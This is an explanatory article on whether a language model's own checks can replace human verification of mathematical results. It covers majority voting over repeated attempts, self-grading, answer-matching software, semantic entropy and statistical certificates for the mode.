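# Can a model's self-verification replace human checking? Repeated attempts, agreement, and what counts as the same approach

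## What would a model's own checks have to do to replace a person's?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and anyone can run it on the same mathematics problem as many times as the budget allows. Self-verification means using the model again to decide whether its output is right. In the simplest proposal, someone runs the model a hundred times on a problem with no answer key, such as a calculation nobody has done before, and accepts the result if ninety of the runs agree, without anyone reading any of them.

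A hundred runs may well cost less than a week of a specialist's time, which makes them an appealing substitute. Whether they are a sound one depends on what the specialist's work provides. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) sampled 200 mathematical conjectures at random and ran language models over them in three passes, which yielded 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A language model then checked these results and accepted all of those from the third pass and 80 to 85% of those from the first two. The researchers looked over the model's checks for obvious errors but left expert review outside the study, so nobody yet knows how many of the 125 results are correct.

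### Attempts, answers and solutions

The same model, given the same question twice, usually produces two different texts. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the mathematician Liu (2026) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A long solution therefore contains thousands of random choices, and an early one, such as setting up coordinates instead of arguing by symmetry, can change the rest of the solution. One complete response drawn this way is called an attempt, or sample.

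A setting known as temperature controls how much the draws vary. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the program draws that token with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose two tokens compete with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities are about 0.84 and 0.16, and at *T* = 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. As *T* approaches zero the program picks the top-scoring token nearly every time and the attempts become copies of one another. A hundred matching answers then carry no more information than one. How far the runs agree is thus partly a matter of a dial that the user sets.

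An attempt at a mathematics problem has a final answer and a solution, which is the whole argument leading to that answer. The answer can be right even when the argument is worthless. For example, a schoolchild who strikes out the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, calls this the false-positive problem and notes that scores based on answers alone overstate what models can do. For this reason, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of the quality of model-written proofs, used one check for the final answer and another for whether the reasoning justifies it. The check on the reasoning was less reliable. A second model disagreed with its verdict in 17 cases, and manual inspection found that the check was wrong in 13 of them. In 10 of those 13, it had accepted a solution with an important step missing.

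Much research mathematics has no short final answer. When the task is to prove a given theorem, every attempt that looks successful ends with that theorem, so the attempts agree whether or not their arguments are valid.

### Three kinds of self-verification

Answer comparison uses only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. The user collects many attempts and measures agreement, which is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. A majority vote returns that answer. A short program can count the answers when they are short enough to match.

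In self-grading, a model is asked whether a solution it wrote is correct. Because the grader reads the argument, this works for proofs as well. Designers often have a separate run do the grading, without the reasoning that led to the solution. In Rethlas, an open-source proving system that Liu describes, the run that referees a proof sees only the proof and its references. "Authors believe their own proofs, and so do models," Liu writes. But the grader still has the same parameters, and so the same training, as the model that wrote the proof. Its verdict can also vary by chance. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that a plain grading prompt at temperature 1.0 gave slightly different outcomes from run to run. Repeating the grading did not solve the problem, because the plain graders in that study passed some invalid proofs again and again.

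Solution comparison checks whether whole attempts reach the result by the same approach, meaning the strategy apart from wording, notation and level of detail. A surveyor who measures a hill by triangulation and then by barometer learns more from a match than one who reads the same barometer twice. Similarly, if two attempts rest on the same false lemma, both fail. Attempts that share no lemma would have to go wrong separately and still reach the same result. But someone must decide whether two solutions that look different really are different, and in self-verification the model itself makes that decision.

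### What a person's check consists of

A model's check would have to be as reliable as a careful referee's, which is a high standard but short of perfection. Good referees seldom pass a wrong proof, but they sometimes do. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses language models to look for errors. It found mistakes in papers that leading journals had already published. In a manuscript on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, it reported a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed.

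The referee's mistakes also differ from the author's. Suppose two checkers each miss a tenth of all wrong solutions. If their misses are independent, only one wrong solution in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, a working mathematician's account of using these tools, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking them to find what is wrong with it. Idrissi finds their objections useful but does not count their agreement as confirmation, reasoning that the models' errors are not independent. This objection applies more strongly to the proposal to rerun one model a hundred times, because there the author and all the checkers are the same system.

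A model's own checks would also have to catch misreadings of the question. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate the validity of a proof's steps from whether the statement proved is the one mathematicians were asking about, and argue that a machine can settle only the validity of the steps. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* gives an example. Its checking agent rejected a proof that divided by a matrix's diagonal entries, because the problem required the matrix to be positive semi-definite, a condition that allows zeros on the diagonal. A human expert had taken for granted that the matrices in question have positive diagonals, as they typically do. The agent applied the definition correctly but missed this convention. Such misreadings are a particular problem for answer comparison, because if a model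 misreads a question the same way every time, a hundred attempts will agree on the answer to a different question.

Finally, a person who approves a result answers for it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, says that mathematicians remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work, according to a summary by the Lorentz Center, where the initiative began. People already answer for some results they have not checked by hand, as an engineer does when signing off on a calculation by trusted software. But the engineer relies on a record of how often the software goes wrong, and that record comes from checks made by other means. Idrissi accepts that evidence of reliability should change mathematicians' habits, but asks how anyone would know that a system was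 still reliable once the checking stopped. A system may behave differently after an update or on a new subject.

People who check a proof often come to understand it as well. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) holds that understanding is the point of mathematics, and that current models often produce solutions that may be correct but are slow and unpleasant to work through. Even a perfect automatic checker would not answer this objection. But the objection is about the purpose of mathematics, and a checker can be reliable without helping anyone understand the proof.

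### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker that can only pass or reject has two ways to fail. False acceptance is passing a wrong solution; false rejection is rejecting a correct one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, did when it searched for errors in its own solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Their rates, scaled to 1,000 solutions, work out to roughly these counts:

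| | Model passes it | Model rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 502 | 3 | 505 |
| Wrong solution | 433 | 62 | 495 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

This model passed 433 of the 495 wrong solutions, a false-acceptance rate of about seven in eight. It rejected 3 of the 505 correct ones, a false-rejection rate of under 1%. When it rejected a solution, the solution was almost always wrong. A pass meant very little, because 46% of the solutions that passed were wrong, compared with just under 50% before checking. Xu and colleagues therefore read a pass only as "no flaw found".

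Stronger models reject far more wrong solutions. Nie and colleagues pooled sixteen verdicts from GPT-5 mini on each solution to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. When they allowed at most 5% of correct solutions to be rejected, the model caught 58% of the wrong ones and passed the other 42%.

How much damage a given false-acceptance rate does depends on how rare correct solutions are. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, *a* the false-acceptance rate and *r* the false-rejection rate. In the analysis of Nie and colleagues, the number of passed solutions that a reviewer must read for each correct one among them is

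1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / (*p*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds on a hard open problem, and the checker has *a* = 40% and *r* = 5%. The reviewer reads about 43 solutions to find one that is right. If *a* falls to 1%, the reviewer reads two. That checker would be very helpful to a reviewer but a poor replacement for one, since half of what it passes is still wrong. For 99% of accepted solutions to be correct with no reviewer, the checker could pass only about one wrong solution in ten thousand. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of these differences, because a checker that rejects everything on this problem is right 99% of the time.

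### Hallucinations and external judges

The errors that slip through are often hallucinations, which are false statements or invalid steps that a model presents as sound. They are hard to see in a proof. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion in the middle can make the whole argument unsound even if every later step is valid in itself. Liu gives an example from an otherwise successful run of Rethlas on a question about algebraic groups. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and the system's rules required it to quote in full any result it cited. It cited a survey of the book instead. The survey contains a version of the theorem, but without the part that the proof relied on. Because the reference was precise, the theorem real and the source respectable, a reader would have had to look it up to notice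 the problem.

An external judge is a person, program or measurement whose verdict does not depend on the model being examined. *Theorist Toolbox* says that verification has to come from a source that the prover cannot satisfy by agreement. The kernel of a proof assistant, a small program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, meets this requirement, so the judge does not have to be human. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tested how well models reason about whether programs are equivalent and found that independent validation caught false claims that the models themselves had accepted.

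An external check can still miss errors. The public tests that accompany programming problems never reject a correct program, and Xu and colleagues found that they caught 82 to 91% of the wrong ones, far more than the models' self-checks caught in mathematics. Yet between 20 and 67% of the programs that passed were wrong, depending on the problem set and the model. A second language model from another company is harder to classify. It is a separate program, but if its training has left it prone to miss the same errors, it adds little independent checking.

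### Why the question is pressing

For most of the history of mathematics, writing a plausible proof took so long that referees could more or less keep up. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, estimate that a model can now generate a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Abrishami's data note for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reports that the share of mathematics preprints on the server arXiv acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August; 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

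Some of the output is too long for a person to read through. Liu puts the formal version of the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis at about 17 million lines. Other output may never get a human reader. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, with no human authors, and Liu says about half of them were unverified at release.

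## How does voting over repeated attempts work, and when do two answers match?

The simplest way to check a model against itself is to let its attempts vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method. Until then, researchers usually ran a model once on a reasoning problem and took the likeliest token at every step. Wang and colleagues drew 40 responses at random instead and returned the answer that came up most often. The procedure has five steps:

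1. Run the model several times on the same question, with the temperature above zero so that the attempts differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each attempt. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues' program took the first number after the words "The answer is".
3. Put equal answers into the same group.
4. Count the attempts in each group.
5. Return the answer that the largest group shares.

In symbols, if *a*ᵢ is the final answer of attempt *i*, the vote returns the answer *a* that makes

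Σᵢ **1**(*a*ᵢ = *a*)

as large as possible, where **1**(*a*ᵢ = *a*) is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because different lines of reasoning can often reach a problem's one correct answer, while faulty ones tend to produce different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. It did little for UL2, a much smaller model that was rarely right, raising its accuracy from 4.1% to 7.3%.

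Current models are much more accurate to begin with. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from mathematics competitions held in 2025 and 2026. With eight votes per question, R1-8B, a small DeepSeek model, got 71.3% right, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 78.0% and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B 84.0%. With 16 votes, from a separate set of attempts, they got 69.6%, 81.3% and 84.2%. Doubling the votes raised gpt-oss-20b's score by about three points and brought no measurable gain for the other two.

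### Ten attempts at one question

Suppose someone picks a three-digit number at random and asks for the probability that it contains at least one 7. There are 900 three-digit numbers, and 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 of them have no 7. That leaves 252, so the probability is 252/900, or 7/25. An easy slip is to count from 000 to 999 instead, which gives 271/1000. Imagine that ten attempts end like this:

| Final answer as written | Attempts | Value |
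|---|---|---|
| 271/1000 | 4 | 0.271 |
| 7/25 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 252/900 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 18/25 | 1 | 0.72 |

If the program compares answers character by character, the largest group is 271/1000 with four votes, and the vote returns a wrong answer. If it compares values, the three ways of writing 0.28 form a group of five, and the vote returns the right answer. Agreement also rises from 40% to 50%, even though the model's ten responses are the same in both cases.

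### Majority accuracy and coverage

Either way, the correct answer was among the ten. Coverage measures how often that happens: it is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, coverage is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

which climbs towards 1 as *k* grows, provided *p* is above zero. Majority accuracy, the chance that the vote is right, need not climb at all. Say a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Sixteen attempts will then include the correct answer 99.7% of the time, but the wrong answer will usually have more votes. More attempts make this worse. By a bound that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved, a vote over a thousand attempts would be right less than 0.1% of the time in this example.

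Ma and Zhang found that, across their three models, the vote over 16 attempts was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32 to 56%). In the rest of the wrong votes, none of the 16 answers was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

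A better way of counting votes cannot close even the 9.3-point gap. Suppose the votes on two questions both split nine, five and two, but the correct answer has nine votes on one question and five on the other. A rule that uses only the counts has to treat both questions the same way. If it always picked the runner-up, it could gain at most 9.3 points and would put at risk the 78.4% that the vote already gets right.

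Telling those two questions apart requires other information, and the model's own probabilities are the easiest to get. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that attempt, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K this way, against 74.4% with equal votes, because it assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, had more success with a different measure. They scored each response by how far the model's next-token probabilities were, on average, from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. They ranked the *N* responses by this score and gave the response ranked *r* a weight of (*N* − *r* + 1)ᵖ, where the user chooses the exponent *p*. With *p* = 0, this is a plain vote. With *p* = 1 and ten attempts, an answer that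 holds the top four ranks gets 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 votes and beats an answer that holds the other six, which gets 21. In their experiments, the weighted vote outperformed the plain vote, but taking the most confident response did worse than the plain vote on mathematics problems with clear final answers.

### Overriding the vote

Ma and Zhang also tested whether more responses could correct a vote. For each question, they collected eight more responses and replaced the vote's answer if at least *k* of the eight agreed on a different one, trying every *k* from 5 to 8. A replacement that turned a wrong answer into a right one was a rescue, and the reverse was a regression.

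Eight more attempts by the same model raised accuracy by only 0.74 points at *k* = 5, and at *k* = 7 and 8 they never replaced an answer. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the new attempts repeated the same wrong answer in 31% of cases. In 60% of cases, no answer appeared five times.

Programs did better. The model wrote eight Python programs to compute the answer, for example by exhaustive search, and the researchers ran them. A program can run correctly and still compute the wrong thing, but at *k* = 5 the programs corrected 2.81 answers per hundred and made only 0.67 wrong. At *k* = 6 they corrected 2.59 and made none wrong. In a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers compared running the programs with asking the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never replaced an answer. This suggests that the benefit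 came from the computer's arithmetic and not just from writing the problem as code, although the replacements involved only five different questions.

Adding a second model corrected the most wrong answers when it was stronger than the first, at 9.04 per hundred with *k* = 5. But the first model was hardly needed in that case: R1-8B gained 14 points when combined with Qwen3-30B, yet still scored slightly below a vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B responses alone. At *k* = 5 and 6, weaker second models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than they corrected.

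### How a program decides that two answers match

All these figures depend on how step 3 groups the answers. The easiest test is to compare characters, but it fails on differences much smaller than the one between 7/25 and 0.28. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based matchers may reject because the model left out the spaces in "f(x) = 2 x" or wrote ∞ where the answer key had +∞. Most matchers therefore start by removing spaces and formatting. Some then compare numbers within a tolerance, to allow for rounding. Others use computer algebra, which subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This method can match √(3 + 2√2) with 1 + √2.

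*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used matchers by rewriting known answers in ways that could not change their meaning. The matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures for one of those settings, which would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

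A tolerance causes the opposite mistake by matching answers that are different. One of the matchers treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and none when it was lower. Off-by-one errors are among the most likely mistakes in counting problems, and this matcher would add the votes for 10,001 to those for 10,000. Rounding to one decimal place would also combine votes for different answers in the ten attempts above, since 0.271 and 0.28 both become 0.3.

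Tolerance also makes the groups depend on the order of the attempts. With the same setting, 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 does not match 10,002. A common shortcut is to compare each new answer with just one member of each existing group. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) gives pseudocode for grouping texts this way. With this shortcut, all three numbers end up in one group if 10,001 comes first, but 10,002 ends up in a separate group if 10,000 comes first.

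### Richardson's theorem

Computer algebra, which seems to avoid these problems by testing for exact equality, cannot work in every case. Daniel Richardson's 1968 theorem concerns expressions built from a variable *x*, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all real *x*. Two expressions *f* and *g* are equal exactly when *f* − *g* is zero everywhere, so equality is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it in every case.

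The theorem rules out a single procedure that settles every pair, but not procedures that settle the pairs people usually meet. A program can compare two fractions by reducing them, and two polynomials by expanding them and comparing coefficients. The theorem also concerns functions of a variable, whereas many final answers are single numbers. A program can decide whether two numbers are equal if both are built from integers with roots and ordinary arithmetic. For numbers that also involve exponentials and logarithms, a decision procedure exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

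If *f* and *g* differ, computing both at enough points with enough precision will eventually show it. It is harder to prove that two expressions are equal when they have agreed at every point so far. For a vote, agreement at twenty random points is usually enough evidence. The theorem does mean that a general matcher must sometimes stop without a verdict. One of the matchers in Xin's test gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, but that was because it could not parse them.

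### How often matchers are wrong

Most measurements of answer matching come from grading, where a program compares a model's answer with an answer key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based matchers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers each matcher accepted were correct, but on average the matchers rejected 14% of correct answers, and 22% on the hardest set. They did worse on answers from stronger models, which solved problems whose answers were more complicated to write. Rules also miss matches that depend on context, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes.

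Rule-based matching fails more often outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct, drawn from many fields. A rule-based matcher accepted 22.2% of them, and a language model trained to match answers accepted 78.7%.

Language models can account for differences in units and wording, but they are more likely than rules are to accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a direct comparison on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some models even accept responses that contain no answer. According to the survey, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average,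 and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. It is therefore safer to discard empty and cut-off attempts before a model compares the rest. Ma and Zhang counted such attempts as abstentions.

Newer models do much better when the answers are simple. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same verdict as exact rules on 99.31% of about 70,000 responses to exam questions with whole-number answers. It was more lenient than the rules 351 times and stricter 132 times. *DocScope* (2026) compared several models with human graders on 150 questions about long documents, and each agreed with them more than 96% of the time. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human graders on 90 to 93% of factual answers that could be partly right.

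Huang and colleagues combined rules with a small model by running the rules first and using the model to check only the answers the rules rejected. This recovered about three points of the correct answers the rules had missed, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right.

A vote has no answer key, and the two kinds of matching mistake affect it differently. Splitting a group makes agreement look lower than it is, which may send a good result to a human reviewer unnecessarily or let a wrong answer win, as in the ten attempts above. Merging two groups makes agreement look higher than it is, so a user who accepts any result with more than 90% agreement may accept one that the attempts did not agree on. A strict matcher is safer for that use.

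If a language model matches the answers, the vote again depends on a model's judgement, not just on counting. That model may be the one being tested. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) used each model to match its own answers and called this a known limitation. For one set of science problems, it instructed the model to treat 6.69 and 6.7 as equal.

### Grouping by meaning: semantic entropy

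Comparing answers written as sentences takes a model, or something like one, because the same fact can be worded in so many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, meaning that if either one were true, the other would have to be true as well. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* illustrates this with a sentence in which John drives his car to the store and another in which he goes to the store by car, which belong in the same group.

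The method then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest version, if *n*_c of the *N* answers fall in group *c*, semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ_c (*n*_c / *N*) ln(*n*_c / *N*).

Entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and with ten answers it reaches its maximum of about 2.30 when no two do. The ten attempts at the probability question, in groups of five, four and one, have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping by exact characters would give 1.42, because it would treat the same answer in different notation as different answers. Entropy also reflects how the answers outside the largest group are spread, which agreement does not. Five matching answers and five that all differ have an entropy of 1.50, compared with 0.94 for the probability question, although agreement is 50% in both cases.

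High entropy is a warning that an answer may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues scored this warning by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning and used only word probabilities.

The method is meant for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. If a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero and the method gives no warning. The method can also separate answers that should be grouped together. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method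 put the answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found such mistakes in all the standard tools. A general-purpose tool for comparing sentences gave an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 to 1,000 pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact, such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". An entailment tool made the opposite mistake, giving only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much wordier than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Hoche and colleagues then trained a comparison tool that also takes the question as input, and it improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests.

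Other studies estimate how often such groupings fail. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a language model, an entailment tool and a similarity measure each agreed with a human rater on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs of short answers that an entailment tool had merged and found 8% of the merges clearly wrong. For structured output, such as commands to other software, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) found that exact matching did better than entailment, scoring 0.75 against 0.60 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

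### Stopping before the end

A vote over 16 attempts takes about 16 times as much compute as one attempt, so users look for ways to stop early. One safe way is to stop once an answer has nine of the 16 votes, because the remaining attempts cannot change the result.

A more ambitious shortcut works within a single attempt. The program interrupts the model's reasoning at intervals, asks for a final answer, and stops the attempt once several answers in a row agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) explains why these answers are not separate votes. Each is based on the same reasoning as the one before it, plus a little more, so an early mistake carries into every later answer, and none comes from a fresh start that could outvote it. Their agreement shows only that the attempt has not changed its answer yet.

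In one example, a model gave the answer 37 ten times in a row while it was still working. A rule that stops after three matching readings would have returned 37, but the model went on to reach the correct answer, 46. Over 1,500 attempts at competition problems, the first answer to appear in three consecutive readings was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished attempts.

The model had not settled on many of its early answers and gave them only because the program prompted it to. When Mo and colleagues worded the prompt in two different ways at the same point in an attempt, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the attempt and 16% of the time in the final third.

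Requiring more readings to agree reduced the loss of accuracy but also saved less text. A rule that required twelve matching readings saved 32% of the text, but it stopped 216 attempts on an answer that the model would later have changed. Stopping prevented the model from correcting a mistake in 155 of these attempts and from losing a right answer in only 16. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 such rules, and none met even the loosest target they had set in advance for accuracy and savings. Repeated readings are therefore a poor guide to when to stop, but stopping early is possible. A rule that used the model's confidence in a trial answer, measured at natural breaks in the reasoning, saved 28% of the text and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

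### Proofs

Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They noted that it could extend to free text if someone found a good way to measure whether two texts agree. In mathematics, such a measure would be most useful for proofs, but it is also hardest to find for them.

One can still take a vote on whether a conjecture is true, with each attempt returning a proof or a refutation. Voting works in large part because wrong attempts scatter over many answers, but here there are only two verdicts, so all the wrong attempts agree. Voting can help even then, and PaLM gained 6.3 points from it on a set of yes-or-no questions. But the vote would only show which verdict the model reaches most often, not whether any of the proofs is valid. One valid proof is enough to establish a conjecture, however many other attempts failed.

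Another option is to give the model all its responses and ask which is most consistent with the rest. Kang and colleagues call this universal self-consistency, following earlier work. It works for any text, but it relies on the model's judgment instead of a count of matching answers. It also scales badly, because all the responses have to fit into one prompt. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell when the number of responses rose from 8 to 16.

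To check long texts, Farquhar and colleagues split short biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared the claim with three new answers to each question. This works for a claim like a date of birth, which keeps its meaning out of context, but often not for a line of a proof, which relies on notation and assumptions from earlier lines and may have no counterpart in another valid proof. Voting over proofs would therefore require a way to decide whether two whole arguments are the same, which is much harder than comparing 7/25 with 0.28.

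## What does agreement between attempts prove?

A vote over final answers estimates a model's mode, the answer it would give most often over unlimited attempts. More attempts can make the user as sure of the mode as they like, but the mode may be wrong, as in the earlier example where 40% of attempts gave the same wrong answer and 30% gave the right one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for questions with two possible answers. Let *B* be 1 if the mode is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the chance that a vote over *m* attempts misses the mode. The chance that the vote is wrong is then

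*B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*.

If the right answer's share of attempts is *ρ*, *V* is at most exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²), which shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. The chance of error is *V* when the mode is right, so it falls towards 0, but it is 1 − *V* when the mode is wrong, so it rises towards 1. The method the researchers later built deals only with the effects of *V*, because one generally can't tell from the attempts alone that a mode is wrong.

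### Independent draws from one distribution

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. A model's repeated attempts seem to be independent, since the random draws in one don't influence those in another. But the theorem also requires each attempt to be more likely right than wrong on the question at hand, which is what the user is trying to find out.

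Someone who weighs a parcel a hundred times on a scale that reads two kilograms heavy is in a similar position. The readings vary independently, and their average is very precise but about two kilograms too high. To learn about the scale's error, the person would have to weigh something whose weight is known or use another scale.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, measured how little repetition on one question says about a model in general. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 150 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and collected 30 attempts at each. The first ten attempts picked out a leading answer, and the other twenty showed how often the model repeated it. Whether one attempt repeated the leading answer had a correlation of 0.48 with whether another attempt at the same problem did. With correlation *ρ*, the average over *n* attempts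 at one problem is as informative about the model's consistency across problems as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

attempts at different problems. Twenty attempts are therefore worth about two, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/*ρ*, or 2.1. The measurement concerns consistency and not accuracy, but the reason applies to both. Some problems suit the model and some do not, and repeating one problem samples only one of them.

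### Two certificates for the mode

It is still useful to know when a vote has found the mode. A user who watches the votes come in and stops as soon as one answer looks safely ahead will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. Ordinary significance tests do not account for this, but two recent methods that turn the vote into a betting game do.

A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each vote, bets half of the current capital that the vote will go to answer A rather than answer B. A vote for A multiplies the capital by 1.5, a vote for B halves it, and any other vote leaves it unchanged. If A and B are equally common, the gambler breaks even on average, and if B is more common, the gambler loses on average. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/*ε* in either case is at most *ε*. A capital of 20 is therefore good evidence, at the 5%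 level, that A is more common than B, even if the user checks after every attempt.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, built the Martingale Majority Certificate on this idea. It runs two bets on the current leader, one against the runner-up and one against all the remaining answers combined, and adjusts the stakes as votes arrive. Sampling stops when both bets have reached 1/*ε*. The guarantee is that the answer returned at that point differs from the mode with probability at most *ε*. If the two most common answers have shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, this takes roughly

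2(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × ln(1/*ε*)

attempts. At *ε* = 5%, shares of 60% and 20% require about 30 attempts, and shares of 40% and 35% about 1,800.

In places Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that the vote is "correct" with high probability, but they bound only the chance that it differs from the mode. Their own results show how often the mode can be wrong. They ran the certificate with *ε* = 10% on 500 competition problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and at most 100 attempts per problem. It used 75 attempts on average and returned the right answer 62.2% of the time, the same as a vote over all 100. Some problems reached the limit without a certificate, so 62.2% is not the accuracy of the certified answers alone, but the method does not guarantee that those answers are 90% accurate.

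The other method, which Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, introduced, tests an answer that the user names before sampling begins. It certifies that answer as the mode when two conditions hold together:

- A bet on the named answer against the current runner-up has reached 3/*ε*. At *ε* = 5% that is a capital of 60, which a gambler who always stakes half would reach after eleven straight votes for the named answer. CITE averages over several stakes, because the best one depends on the unknown shares.
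- A lower bound on the named answer's share exceeds an upper bound on the share of any answer that has not appeared yet.

The second condition guards against a more common answer that, by chance, has not appeared yet. An answer with share *u* is missing from all *t* attempts with probability (1 − *u*)ᵗ. CITE sets the upper bound on an unseen answer's share at the smallest *u* for which (1 − *u*)ᵗ / *u* is at most *ε*/3. At *ε* = 5%, the bound is 24% after 20 attempts and about 7% after 100. The runner-up bet and the two bounds each fail with probability at most *ε*/3, so the chance of wrongly certifying an answer is at most *ε*.

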